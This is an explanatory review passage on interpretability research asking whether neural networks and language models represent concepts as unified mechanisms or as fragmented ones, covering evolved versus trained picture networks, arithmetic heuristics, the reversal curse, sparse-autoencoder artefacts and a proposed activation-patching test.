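If researchers can locate that internal step, changing it should distinguish the two algorithms. But in some of the networks that Méloux and colleagues examined, more than one algorithm passed even tests of this kind. Whether those networks count as representing "both 1" depends on which of the matching descriptions a researcher chooses, unless a further requirement, such as a limit on the complexity of the mapping, rules one out.

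## What is the difference between a fragmented and a unified concept?

A model might use one mechanism to recognise that a car wash needs the car and a separate one to recognise that a tyre shop does. Whether it "has the concept" then depends partly on how many mechanisms it uses for such cases.

A concept is unified if the network uses one mechanism for it wherever the concept applies. It is fragmented if separate mechanisms do the same work, each in only some contexts. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) calls such a concept "fractured" and compares it to a program with the same code pasted into several files.

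Two versions of the invented travel network show the difference. Both give "walk" a score of 2 for nearby places. In the unified version, c is 1 whenever the car has to be at the destination:

logit("drive") = 1 + 3c

In the fragmented version, c₁ is 1 only for car wash errands that need the car, and c₂ is 1 only for tyre shop errands that need it:

logit("drive") = 1 + 3c₁ + 3c₂

An errand involves only one of the two places, so the networks give the same scores on every question. But if someone changes a single 3 to 0, the unified network recommends walking to both places, while the fragmented one makes that mistake for only one of them. A linear probe could miss the difference, because it could add c₁ and c₂ and recover the constraint perfectly.

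Entanglement is a separate flaw, in which unrelated concepts interfere with each other. If changing c also changed whether the network recommended an umbrella, c would be entangled with the network's treatment of the weather, even though there is only one c. Kumar and colleagues give the example of an image generator in which the neurons that change someone's hair colour also change the foliage in the background. They call a representation "factored" if it keeps independent things apart. They expect fragmentation and entanglement to occur together, but a network could have either one alone.

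A concept is distributed when many neurons each carry part of it, which is different from either flaw. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* quotes one picture of an ideal network, which has a single neuron for each visual feature, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. Many researchers instead expect a concept to correspond to a direction in the hidden state, which usually involves many neurons. If a hundred neurons each hold a hundredth of c, and every computation that needs the constraint adds them up, the concept is distributed but unified. Conversely, the concept would be fragmented even if c₁ and c₂ each had a neuron of their own.

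### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that produce the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's x and y coordinates, its distance from the centre and a constant, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network once for each pixel produces the whole picture, so the picture shows the network's output for every pixel in the frame.

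The same method works for the neurons inside the network. Colouring each pixel by how active a neuron is there gives a picture of that neuron's behaviour. A researcher can then look through these pictures layer by layer to see how the network builds up the skull. Nobody can do this for a language model, because it can't be run on every possible text.

One of the two networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures at a time and chose one or more as parents. The software made copies of the networks that generated them, with changes that could include different weights or added neurons and connections. Other visitors could continue from any published picture, and the site set no target.

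The researchers trained the other network by gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. They first converted the evolved network into an ordinary layered one that performs the same computation. Then they replaced its weights with random ones and trained it for 100,000 steps to reproduce the skull's 65,536 pixels, which it did almost perfectly. This architecture could also have held the evolved network's solution, but training produced a different one.

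The skull is nearly symmetrical, and the two networks produce this symmetry differently. In the evolved network, symmetrical patterns appear in early layers and persist, and particular neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. A single neuron can be enough to create symmetry. Some neurons in these networks compute

g(x) = 2e^(−x²) − 1

which is about 0.56 at both x = 0.5 and x = −0.5. Any later neuron that gets its horizontal position only from g treats the left and right sides identically, so the network needs to specify an eye socket only once.

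In the trained network, the neurons' pictures show irregular shapes, many of which look nothing like a skull. The two sides do not seem to match until the final layer. Kumar and colleagues conclude that this network draws each side separately.

They then changed one weight at a time. In the evolved network, one weight opens and closes the mouth, and another produces a wink, which breaks the symmetry but leaves a recognisable skull. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the picture and almost always breaks the symmetry in a disorderly way. The researchers picked favourable examples for both networks but published the full set. They found the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem around the top of the fruit, while changing a weight in the trained network tends to alter the stem and the body together.

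The trained network could have a unified representation of symmetry that is distributed across many neurons, which look disorderly one at a time but combine into orderly directions. Kumar and colleagues tested this by recombining each layer's neurons into its main directions of variation, and by changing many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked fragmented, and the evolved one still changed in meaningful ways. These results make a distributed but unified representation less likely, although the researchers largely judged by eye which changes were meaningful.

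### Why testing the outputs can't separate them

Suppose someone receives one of the two skull networks, doesn't know which, and can see only the colours it outputs. If the outputs are identical, then for any set of pixels

P(outputs | evolved network) / P(outputs | trained network) = 1

By Bayes' rule, seeing all 65,536 pixels leaves the odds unchanged. Kumar and colleagues call the trained skull an "imposter" for this reason. The real outputs differ very slightly, but a tiny error in a pixel's colour would not reveal which network reuses its representation of symmetry.

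This goes further than the earlier point that a correct answer may come from a shortcut. More questions can often expose a shortcut, but here there are none left to ask. It also differs from the problem of finding several circuits that explain one network, because these two networks work differently.

The argument applies only when someone has tested every input that matters. The two networks would probably draw different things outside the frame, at positions where neither was trained. No one can test every input to a language model, so unusual questions may still provide evidence about its internal representations. But the skull example shows that we can't infer a unified concept from excellent performance.

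The experiments with single weights show that we can tell the networks apart by changing them. Thomas (2025) gives a theoretical version of this argument in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*. Different internal mechanisms can produce the same results even under every change to the observable variables, so an experimenter has to change something internal to distinguish them.

Further training is another way to separate them. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, introduce the idea with the function y = |x|, whose graph is a symmetrical V. A network can compute it in at least two ways:

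unified: y = k × [max(0, x) + max(0, −x)], with k = 1

fragmented: y = a × max(0, x) + b × max(0, −x), with a = b = 1

Suppose we now train each network to steepen the right side to a slope of 1.2, using only positive values of x. If training changes only k in the unified network, the left side becomes steeper too and the V stays symmetrical. In the fragmented network, a rises to 1.2 but b stays at 1, because max(0, −x) is zero for every training example.

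Lehman and Stanley repeatedly trained networks towards a new pattern and back again on half of the inputs, then measured how much the networks forgot on the other half. Both the unified networks they had built by hand for simple functions and the evolved picture networks forgot substantially less than ordinary trained ones. Training new networks to imitate unified representations also reduced forgetting, which suggests that the representation matters and not just the network's unusual origin.

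These results may be better evidence of entanglement than of fragmentation. In the fragmented V, training the right side to a slope of 1.2 and back to 1 leaves the left side unchanged, so this network would forget nothing. The left side gets worse only if it depends on weights that training on the right side changes. To detect fragmentation, a researcher would check the left side halfway through a cycle, when the right side has its new slope.

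Examples that contradict the symmetry can break it even in a unified network, and so can a new slope that is too far from the old one. There is also sometimes more than one correct way to unify a concept. Between −1 and 1, |x| fits both a single V and a repeating zigzag, and a network could reuse one mechanism to produce either shape.

### How much the skull can show

The skull example shows that two networks can match in their outputs and differ greatly inside. Kumar and colleagues also propose that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce fragmented and entangled representations, but three pictures from very small networks are weak evidence for such a broad hypothesis.

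One difficulty is that each network learned only one picture, so nothing in its training rewarded it for representing symmetry as a general fact about skulls. Training on thousands of skulls might make a single representation of symmetry easier to learn. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility, but add that more examples might instead produce more fragments with a lower error.

The evolved skull also became symmetrical early, between the 20th and 36th steps of its ancestry, long before anything resembled a skull, and people tend to like symmetrical pictures. Its network started small and grew, with no final target. The trained network differed in all these respects, so the comparison can't show which of them matters. Kumar and colleagues describe an older experiment by Woolley and Stanley in which a similar evolutionary method had to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, without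 human choices along the way. It found much more bloated networks, so aiming directly at a target may matter more than gradient descent itself.

Gradient descent can also produce a more orderly network than it did for the skull. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the weights that fixed the evolved network's wiring, randomised the others and trained it again. Many of its neurons became symmetrical, though the network remained less orderly than the original. They also repeatedly removed neurons from a densely connected network, dropping one of any two in the same layer that behaved almost alike. This cut the network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetrical patterns. Three standard methods of removing the same number of weights did not make the patterns clearer or more symmetrical.

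The improvement depended on the number of layers, and the best number differed for each picture. Do and colleagues measured the improvement by the share of weights that could change slightly with the object still recognisable to a vision-language model. This is a loose measure of unification, because a weight that does almost nothing also counts.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that perfect unification may be unattainable. Even the evolved skull is slightly asymmetrical, and some of its weights affect one side more than the other. Asking how far a single mechanism accounts for a concept is more realistic than classifying each concept as fragmented or unified.

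### Transformers that keep independent things apart

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) provide some of the best evidence against a pessimistic view of ordinary training. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next token in artificial sequences. Five hidden processes ran side by side, and each token combined one output from each. There were 432 possible combinations, and the model received each one only as a single number, such as 347, with nothing to indicate that it had five parts.

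To predict well, the model needs to estimate the state of each process. Each process has three dimensions of state, one of which is redundant because the estimates are normalised. The model could track all the combinations together or track each process separately:

together: 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions

separately: 5 × (3 − 1) = 10 dimensions

After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the hidden states, whereas tracking the combinations together would have required 135. The dimensions for different processes were also nearly at right angles to each other, so changing the estimate for one process would hardly affect the others.

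The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, which made tracking the processes separately less accurate. The models still adopted the separate form within a few hundred training steps. Under heavy noise, they later added dimensions and recovered some of the lost accuracy. The models therefore seem to have a tendency to separate independent things, even when doing so temporarily makes them less accurate.

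Shai and colleagues call this a reason for "representational optimism", the attitude that Kumar and colleagues question. It is a good reason to doubt that ordinary training always produces entanglement, but it is much less informative about fragmentation. The models probably didn't store several copies of the same estimate, because they used so few dimensions, but separate mechanisms could still write to the same dimensions in different contexts. Testing for that would require the same process to appear in two settings, such as two sets of tokens, so that the model could either reuse one mechanism or learn two.

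### Training for unified representations

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tried to produce unified representations deliberately. Their method adds a second network, a "unified factored organizer", which compresses the main network's activity into a few numbers and tries to reconstruct it. The main network's training then minimises

total error = task error + λ × reconstruction error

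where λ sets the strength of the extra pressure. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so this encourages the main network to find a regular solution.

In networks trained to draw the butterfly, the method produced more symmetrical neurons than ordinary training, though not with every random starting point. The butterfly's body was also slightly less accurate. One of the successful networks had many redundant neurons with similar regular patterns. A network can therefore have regular neurons without being unified, since unification would require it to represent each feature once.

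The researchers also trained small transformers on division modulo 97, a form of clock arithmetic in which numbers return to 0 after 96. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1. The models trained on half of the 9,312 problems. Such models often memorise their training problems long before they can solve new ones, a delay known as grokking. The table gives the median number of training steps before a model solved at least 99% of the other half. Weight decay is a common technique that keeps shrinking a network's weights during training.

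| Training method | Median steps | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay only | 98,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Weight decay and the best organizer | 8,000 | 8 of 8 |
| Neither | 1,255,000 | 8 of 8 |
| The best organizer only | 11,000 | 6 of 8 |

Speedups of about 12 and 114 times do not directly measure unification. A second type of organizer cut the median from 98,000 steps to 33,000 even when it kept its random initial weights, and to 13,000 when it was trained, so part of the benefit may come from any pressure to use fewer dimensions. A third type, used without weight decay, succeeded in only one of eight runs. The experiments support the claim that gradient descent can find more regular solutions if something besides the task rewards them. Sheppard and colleagues haven't yet tried the method on large language models.

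### Why the evidence about language models is mixed

Kumar and colleagues' evidence about language models comes mostly from the models' answers. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but gave ten as the total for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. The researchers infer that it used different mechanisms for stationery and animals. But a single adding mechanism would also fail if an earlier step passed it the wrong numbers for the animals.

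GPT-4 solved both problems. It may have acquired one general mechanism for adding, or its separate mechanisms may have covered more cases. We can't tell which from its correct answers alone.

Kumar and colleagues also cite studies of models' internals. A transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello tracked the board partly through rules for particular squares, such as a rule for what to update when someone plays A4 and two neighbouring squares are occupied. This is more direct evidence of fragmentation, since a person would apply one rule everywhere. But a network that updates the whole board in one pass may need some separate computation for each square.

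Their other example, how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, is less convincing. The model's two routes handle different parts of the same calculation, and the model also used its last-digit feature outside ordinary sums, which is the kind of reuse a unified concept requires.

Sheppard and colleagues report evidence of both unified and fragmented concepts in language models. Researchers have found simple, regular structures in the models for counting, colours and days of the week. But GPT-5's score for following instructions fell by 18.3% when researchers reworded prompts without changing their meaning. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) similarly accepts that a network's abilities can split into disconnected fragments and that some networks find simple structures that apply across their whole domain.

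Sheppard and colleagues suggest that the amount of training data may explain why some concepts are fragmented and others are unified. Many solutions fit a small number of examples, and most of them may be fragmented, but fewer fit a large and varied set. If so, the same model could have a unified concept of addition, which appears throughout its training text, and a fragmented concept of what an errand requires, which people rarely write down.

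## Which tests could tell a fragmented concept from a unified one in a language model?

Researchers can't tell from correct answers alone whether one mechanism produced them, so they have to check whether the same internal parts perform the same function in different contexts. Four tests do this, and each can give the wrong result.

### Four tests and what can fool them

Suppose we want to know whether a model uses one mechanism for the need to bring the car to a car wash and to a tyre shop. The fragmented version of the invented network uses c₁ for the car wash and c₂ for the tyre shop:

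logit("drive") = 1 + 3c₁ + 3c₂

The unified version has a single c for both.

1. Train a probe in one context and try it in another. A probe trained on car wash errands learns to read c₁ in the fragmented network. At the tyre shop c₁ is always 0, so the probe does no better than guessing there. In the unified network it reads c and works in both places. In a real model, though, a probe might transfer because it has learned something else that the two contexts share, such as a style of wording. It might also fail to transfer when the concept is unified. If every tyre shop question shifts the hidden state by the same amount, only the probe's threshold may be wrong, so researchers should compare AUC as well as accuracy.

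2. Copy a hidden state from one context into another. We could take the state from a car wash errand that needs the car and copy it into a trip to pay a bill at the tyre shop. If the answer changes to "drive", the tyre shop question can apparently use the car wash encoding. But the fragmented network passes this test too. The copied state has c₁ = 1, and the network adds c₁ and c₂ together, so the logit for "drive" rises from 1 to 4, past the 2 for "walk". Two mechanisms that merge before the answer can therefore look like one. The copied state might also contain the answer "drive" and no concept at all.

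3. Disable a component in one context and see whether others break. This test correctly distinguishes the two invented networks. In a real model, disabling a component that helps to read any question would spoil everything and make the concept look unified. Researchers therefore need control questions with similar words and answers that don't depend on the concept. Backup components cause the opposite problem, because nothing breaks when only one of them is missing.

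4. Edit a fact and follow it to its consequences. Suppose researchers change a model's weights so that it says a certain tyre shop now sends a van to customers' homes. With a unified concept, the model should also stop recommending the drive and stop reminding people to take their car keys. If only the edited sentence changes, the model may store the fact separately from its consequences. But the edit may also have been shallow, adding a new reply to one question and leaving the old mechanism in place. A consequence can also fail to appear because working it out takes more steps than the model can manage before it answers.

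### One concept in three languages

Translating a question changes almost every token but keeps its meaning, so translation suits the copying test. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Their attribution graphs for the three prompts shared features for smallness, opposites and largeness. Other features tracked the language of the prompt.

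The researchers then suppressed the features for opposites and activated synonym features taken from an English prompt. In all three languages, the model now gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the question. The copied features evidently encoded the operation of finding a synonym, because a copied English answer would have come out in English.

The sharing is partial and is greatest in the middle layers. The layers that process the input and produce the answer are more specific to each language. The amount of sharing also seems to depend on the model. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

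### One task, two ways of asking

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B for the opposites of the same words in different ways, and its accuracy varied by as much as a factor of four with the wording. The researchers found a mechanism that different wordings share, even though such variation can suggest narrow routines that each handle only some wordings.

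One study compared instructions, such as "The capital city of Japan is", with lists of examples, such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". It applied the logit lens to each attention head's output and looked for heads whose top ten words included a description of the task, such as "cities" for capitals. Across 17 tasks, an average of 73% of these heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were the same for both styles of prompt. A head could get "cities" from the instruction by copying the word "city", but the list of examples doesn't contain that word.

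Yang and colleagues tested whether the heads affect the answer by averaging the heads' outputs over many prompts and copying the average into the bare prompt "Japan:". Averaging removes most of the information about any particular answer. The model then named more capitals, and the increase was similar whether the average came from instructions or examples. Outputs from a related task, naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect.

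When the model failed, fewer of these heads were active, and their activity was weaker. Strengthening them corrected some of the failures. In other cases, a second task competed with the intended one. Given "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model answered "America", but the intended answer was Dodge, the car's producer. The second example fits both "who makes it" and "which country is it from", and prompts like this activated the country heads more strongly and the producer heads more weakly.

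A model can perform inconsistently across different wordings of a task and still have one mechanism for it, if some wordings trigger that mechanism weakly. The attention heads identified as this mechanism accounted for about 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task. The criterion for choosing them was also loose, since a head qualified if one of its top ten words matched the task in at least a tenth of the prompts.

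Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* They chose attention heads by their effect on the answer instead of by the words the heads decode to. For each of two prompt styles, instructions and examples, they found the 20 heads that did most to restore a task when the prompt no longer specified it. The two sets shared seven heads in Llama-3.2-3B and only four in Llama-3.1-8B.

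Four shared heads is still far more than chance, since two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.4 on average (20 × 20 / 1,024). Davidson and colleagues also combined the outputs of each set into a single vector and added it to the model's hidden states. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one, as we would expect if they carried different information. In some models, though, adding the same vector twice worked about as well as adding both.

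The two studies can both be right, because a model may use separate heads to work out the task from instructions and from examples, then shared heads to represent it. An overlap of 73% or 20% therefore depends as much on how researchers chose the heads as on how unified the concept is.

### Is arithmetic a bag of tricks?

The best-known evidence of fragmentation in a language model comes from arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four open models solve short problems such as 226 − 68. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's correct answers. Many of these neurons responded to a narrow numerical pattern. One raised the model's scores for numbers between 150 and 180 when the result of a subtraction fell in that range. Others responded to a remainder or to the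 size of one of the numbers in the problem.

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", because they found neither a general algorithm nor a table of memorised sums. The set of heuristics also differs between operations. For example, about 45% of the neurons important for addition were not important for subtraction, multiplication or division.

They then disabled all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fitted the type, and by less on other problems. We would expect this difference if the neurons were fragments. The model still solved many of the problems that fitted the type because other neurons supported the same answers.

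Narrow neurons can also form one representation together. Suppose one neuron supports results from 150 to 180, another supports results from 140 to 165, and a third supports results ending in 8. The only result that all three support is 158. The group represents 158 although no single neuron does, just as a distributed concept can be spread across many neurons. Neurons that look like separate tricks when examined one at a time could therefore be parts of a single code for numbers.

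Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. If the errors came from gaps between fragments, the problems it got wrong should have had fewer relevant neurons, but they had slightly more on average. Those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support, so the errors seem to come from weak support rather than missing rules.

Later studies examined whether models use the same heuristics when a sum appears in another form. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested three Llama models on bare sums, Python code and word problems. Some neurons were important in all three formats. Disabling them sharply reduced the model's support for the right answer in each format, while disabling the same number of random neurons had little effect.

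Naganna and colleagues also took arithmetic problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. They conclude that the failures came from the state of a shared circuit, not from separate circuits.

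The repair is weaker evidence than it seems, because both runs involved the same numbers. The researchers copied neurons from layers in which a probe could already read the result, so the patch may simply have delivered the answer. A donor with different numbers would help settle this. If we copy from 12 + 30 into a failed 44 + 22, an output of 42 would mean the patch carries an answer, while 66 would mean it has restored the ability to add. The study's design includes donors with different numbers, but the researchers discuss recovery rates only for matching ones.

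The shared neurons may also not have exactly the same role in every format. When the researchers classified the neurons of Llama 3 8B separately in each format, an average of only 31% received exactly the same set of labels in all three, though the figure for addition was 54%.

de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, tested 13 models on additions and subtractions written in digits or in words. For each format they found the top 1% of units by their influence on the model's own answer. Their measure of overlap divides the number of units in both sets by the number in either. The last column below converts it to the share of one set's units that also appear in the other.

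| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with digits | Share of units in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 25% |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 14% |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 13% |

Two random sets of this size would have an overlap of about 0.005, so the models reuse some units across formats, but most units differ between formats. Models with more overlap tended to be more accurate in English (r = 0.75) and Spanish (r = 0.58). The trend in Italian was not statistically significant.

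Low overlap could mean that models have a separate way of adding in Italian, or that they never start adding. The second explanation is possible because the researchers measured overlap on wrong answers as well as right ones, and nearly all the Italian answers were wrong. The results for single problems also fit it better. When a problem written in words hardly engaged the circuit for digits, the model almost never solved it. If the model had a separate mechanism that worked for Italian, it should have solved some problems without the circuit for digits.

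When a problem engaged the circuit for digits, the model was more likely to solve it but still often failed. A simpler measure, the model's uncertainty about the next token, predicted success about as well as whether the circuit was engaged in English, and better in the other two languages. de Varda and colleagues also point out that using the same units doesn't prove that a model uses the same algorithm.

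Arithmetic in these models may therefore be fragmented, because different numbers and operations engage different neurons. But it may also be unified across formats, because a sum seems to rely on some of the same neurons whether it appears in digits, words or code.

### Facts that work in one direction

A language model trained on "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" often can't complete "Mary Stone's husband is". Researchers call this the reversal curse. It also appears when they edit a model's facts, since changing a fact in one direction generally doesn't update the other. People read the two sentences as the same fact, so the failure suggests that the model stores it in disconnected pieces.

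In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) propose that the model doesn't connect its different representations of the same person. It builds one in its early layers when it reads "Mary Stone" and another in its late layers when it is about to write her name. If nothing binds the two, learning about one does not affect the other.

Wang and Sun tested this on small transformers and made-up facts. The networks learned many pairs of facts in both directions and others in only one direction, and then had to supply the missing direction. They were scored by the average of 1 / rank, where rank is the position of the right answer in the network's ranking of all candidates. A right answer in first place scores 1, and one in second place scores 0.5.

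In one version, each person and each relation had its own single vector, so the researchers had in effect supplied the unified concepts. The networks scored between 0.81 and 0.98. In the other version, each person had a first name and a last name that they shared with other people, as in ordinary text, and accuracy fell to 0.0%.

Shared names cause a second problem, which Wang and Sun call entanglement. Let α and β be the activity of the neurons that respond to two people's names, and let g_a and g_b be the changes that training calls for in the two people's representations. The actual change for the first person is proportional to

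|α|² g_a + (α · β) g_b

If |α|² is 1 and α · β is 0.5, half of every correction meant for Mary Jones also affects Mary Stone.

Wang and Sun next redesigned the network so that it predicted a person's internal representation instead of the name's tokens. The redesigned network often supplied the missing direction, but it did worse with more layers or when more people shared names. Adding a memory layer, which stores each name almost separately, improved it substantially. An ordinary transformer with the same memory layer still failed, so in this setting the unconnected representations seem to be the main obstacle.

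The experiments show that splitting a concept can cause the reversal curse and that joining it can remove the curse. They don't show that split concepts cause the curse in large models. Wang and Sun had to give the network the location of each person's representation, and they acknowledge that their solution is specific to this task.

The reversal curse is also weak evidence about whether a model understands marriage. If the model could name Mary Stone's husband when the sentence about Tom Smith's wife was in the prompt, it would know how to reverse the relation, and only the stored fact would be fragmented.

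### When a model breaks its own definition

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues tested whether models can use the concepts they define. They used seven models, all released by early 2025, and 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to recognise examples of each concept, write examples, and edit examples to fit or not fit the concept.

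The "potemkin rate" is the rate of errors on these tasks when the model had defined the concept correctly. It was 0.40 for both writing and editing examples. For recognising examples, the models were wrong about 27% of the time, but the reported rate is 0.55 because the researchers doubled it so that guessing would score 1.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who can define a haiku can nearly always recognise one. If a model can misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, a good definition is much weaker evidence that it has the concept. Their results support this argument about behaviour fairly well, but it would be stronger if people had done the same tasks. The researchers rely instead on examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make.

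The researchers also asked each model to write something that did or did not fit a concept, and later asked it, in a separate conversation, whether the text fitted. The two answers conflicted about 11% of the time, or 0.22 after doubling. From this, they infer that the models "contain conflicting representations of the same idea".

The conflicts don't require two representations. Suppose a model has one correct representation of a concept, makes a slip in 5% of the texts it writes, and misjudges 7% of the texts it reads. If the errors are independent, the answers conflict in

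0.05 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.95 ≈ 11%

of cases. The paper's opening example fits this explanation well. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a line that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't. A person who knows exactly what a rhyme is can do the same when stuck for a word.

The researchers' other measure doesn't support their inference much either. They had each model write new questions about a concept, answer them, and grade its own answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were by far the most inconsistent models on the first test but among the better ones on the second. Gemini 2.0 Flash was fairly consistent on the first test and did worst on the second. If both tests measured conflicting representations, we would expect them to rank the models more similarly.

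To test whether a model's concept of rhyme is fragmented, researchers could disable the components it uses to judge rhymes and then ask it to write a poem. If it rhymes as well as before, and its judgements on other topics are unaffected, it probably uses separate mechanisms for writing and judging rhymes. If it can no longer do either, its original mistakes more likely came from the difficulty of writing.

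### When the fragments belong to the tool

Looking inside a model can also produce false fragments. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, which approximates a hidden state h with dictionary items d₁, d₂ and so on:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each item has length 1, and each a says how active the item is. In a common version, training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × (a₁ + a₂ + …)

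so the tool prefers descriptions with little total activity.

Suppose a model uses a single direction p for every errand that requires bringing an object, and adds a direction t, at right angles to p, for anything involving a tailor. When someone takes a coat to be shortened, the hidden state is p + t. The autoencoder can describe this state with separate items for p and t, for a total activity of 1 + 1 = 2. Or it can learn one combined item, (p + t)/√2, with an activity of √2, about 1.41. Both reproduce the hidden state exactly, but training favours the combined item because its total activity is lower.

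The item for p then does not activate on tailor errands, although p is present in the hidden state. Researchers call this feature absorption. They would see a feature for "the object must come along" that activates on car washes and tyre shops but misses the tailor for no apparent reason. With a larger dictionary, the tool may give each of the three places its own combined item. This is feature splitting, and it would make a unified concept look like three fragments.

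Researchers can check for this by comparing the items. In the example, any two of the three combined items have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because they all contain p. Researchers can also remove p directly from the hidden state and see whether the model's advice changes for all three places. Training dictionaries of several sizes also helps, since fragments that appear only in the larger dictionaries may come from the tool.

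The tool can also make the opposite mistake and show one feature where two separate mechanisms write to the same direction. The shared features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are more convincing because Lindsey and colleagues also changed them in the original model and saw the answers change in every language.

### A proposed test across three errands

The following proposed experiment tests whether a model has one concept of "the object must be at the place of service" for a car wash, a tyre shop and a tailor. The numbers come from the invented network.

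A walk-or-drive question wouldn't work for the tailor, because a person can carry a coat. Every question therefore asks whether to take the object along or leave it at home. Each place has one errand that needs the object and one that doesn't:

| Place | The object must come | The object can stay at home |
|---|---|---|
| Car wash | have the car washed | buy a gift card |
| Tyre shop | have new tyres fitted | pay last month's bill |
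| Tailor | have a coat shortened | pay for an earlier repair |

The model answers with the letter A or B. If "take it" is A in the donor question, it should be B in the question that receives the patch. A copied preference for the letter A would then push the answer towards leaving the object at home, so it could not be mistaken for the concept.

In the unified network, "leave it" scores 2 and "take it" scores 1 + 3c. In the fragmented network, "take it" scores 1 + 3c₁ + 3c₂ + 3c₃, where each place has its own number. Copying a whole state would raise "take it" by 3 in both networks, because the fragmented one adds its three numbers, so this can't distinguish them. The experimenter should instead copy only the part of the state that the receiving place normally uses. For the tailor, that is c in the unified network and c₃ in the fragmented one. In a real model, researchers would find this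 part with a separate set of questions about the same place.

The three numbers in each cell of the next table show how much the patch should raise the margin for "take it" if the concept is unified, fragmented or absent, in that order.

| Donor errand, which needs the object | Gift card at the car wash | Bill at the tyre shop | Bill at the tailor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the car washed | +3 / +3 / 0 | +3 / 0 / 0 | +3 / 0 / 0 |
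| Have new tyres fitted | +3 / 0 / 0 | +3 / +3 / 0 | +3 / 0 / 0 |
| Have a coat shortened | +3 / 0 / 0 | +3 / 0 / 0 | +3 / +3 / 0 |

The cells on the diagonal, where both errands involve the same place, are positive controls. If they are near zero, the concept may be absent, or the experimenter may have patched the wrong part of the model. Zeros elsewhere are evidence of fragmentation only if the diagonal shows a clear effect. As a further control, a patch from an errand that doesn't need the object should change nothing.

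A real model would probably fall somewhere in between, which a simple score can express:

unity = average effect between different places / average effect within the same place

The score is 1 for the unified network and 0 for the fragmented one. Suppose the car wash and the tyre shop share a mechanism but the tailor has its own. Two of the six cells that pair different places would show +3 and the other four 0, for an average of 1. The score would be 1/3, and the pattern in the table would suggest that the model has a concept of bringing a car to be serviced that doesn't extend to coats.

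Researchers should then repeat the experiment, patching whole states. If those patches work between all three places but the narrower ones don't, the model has separate ways of recognising that the object must come along, while still feeding them into a common step before the answer.
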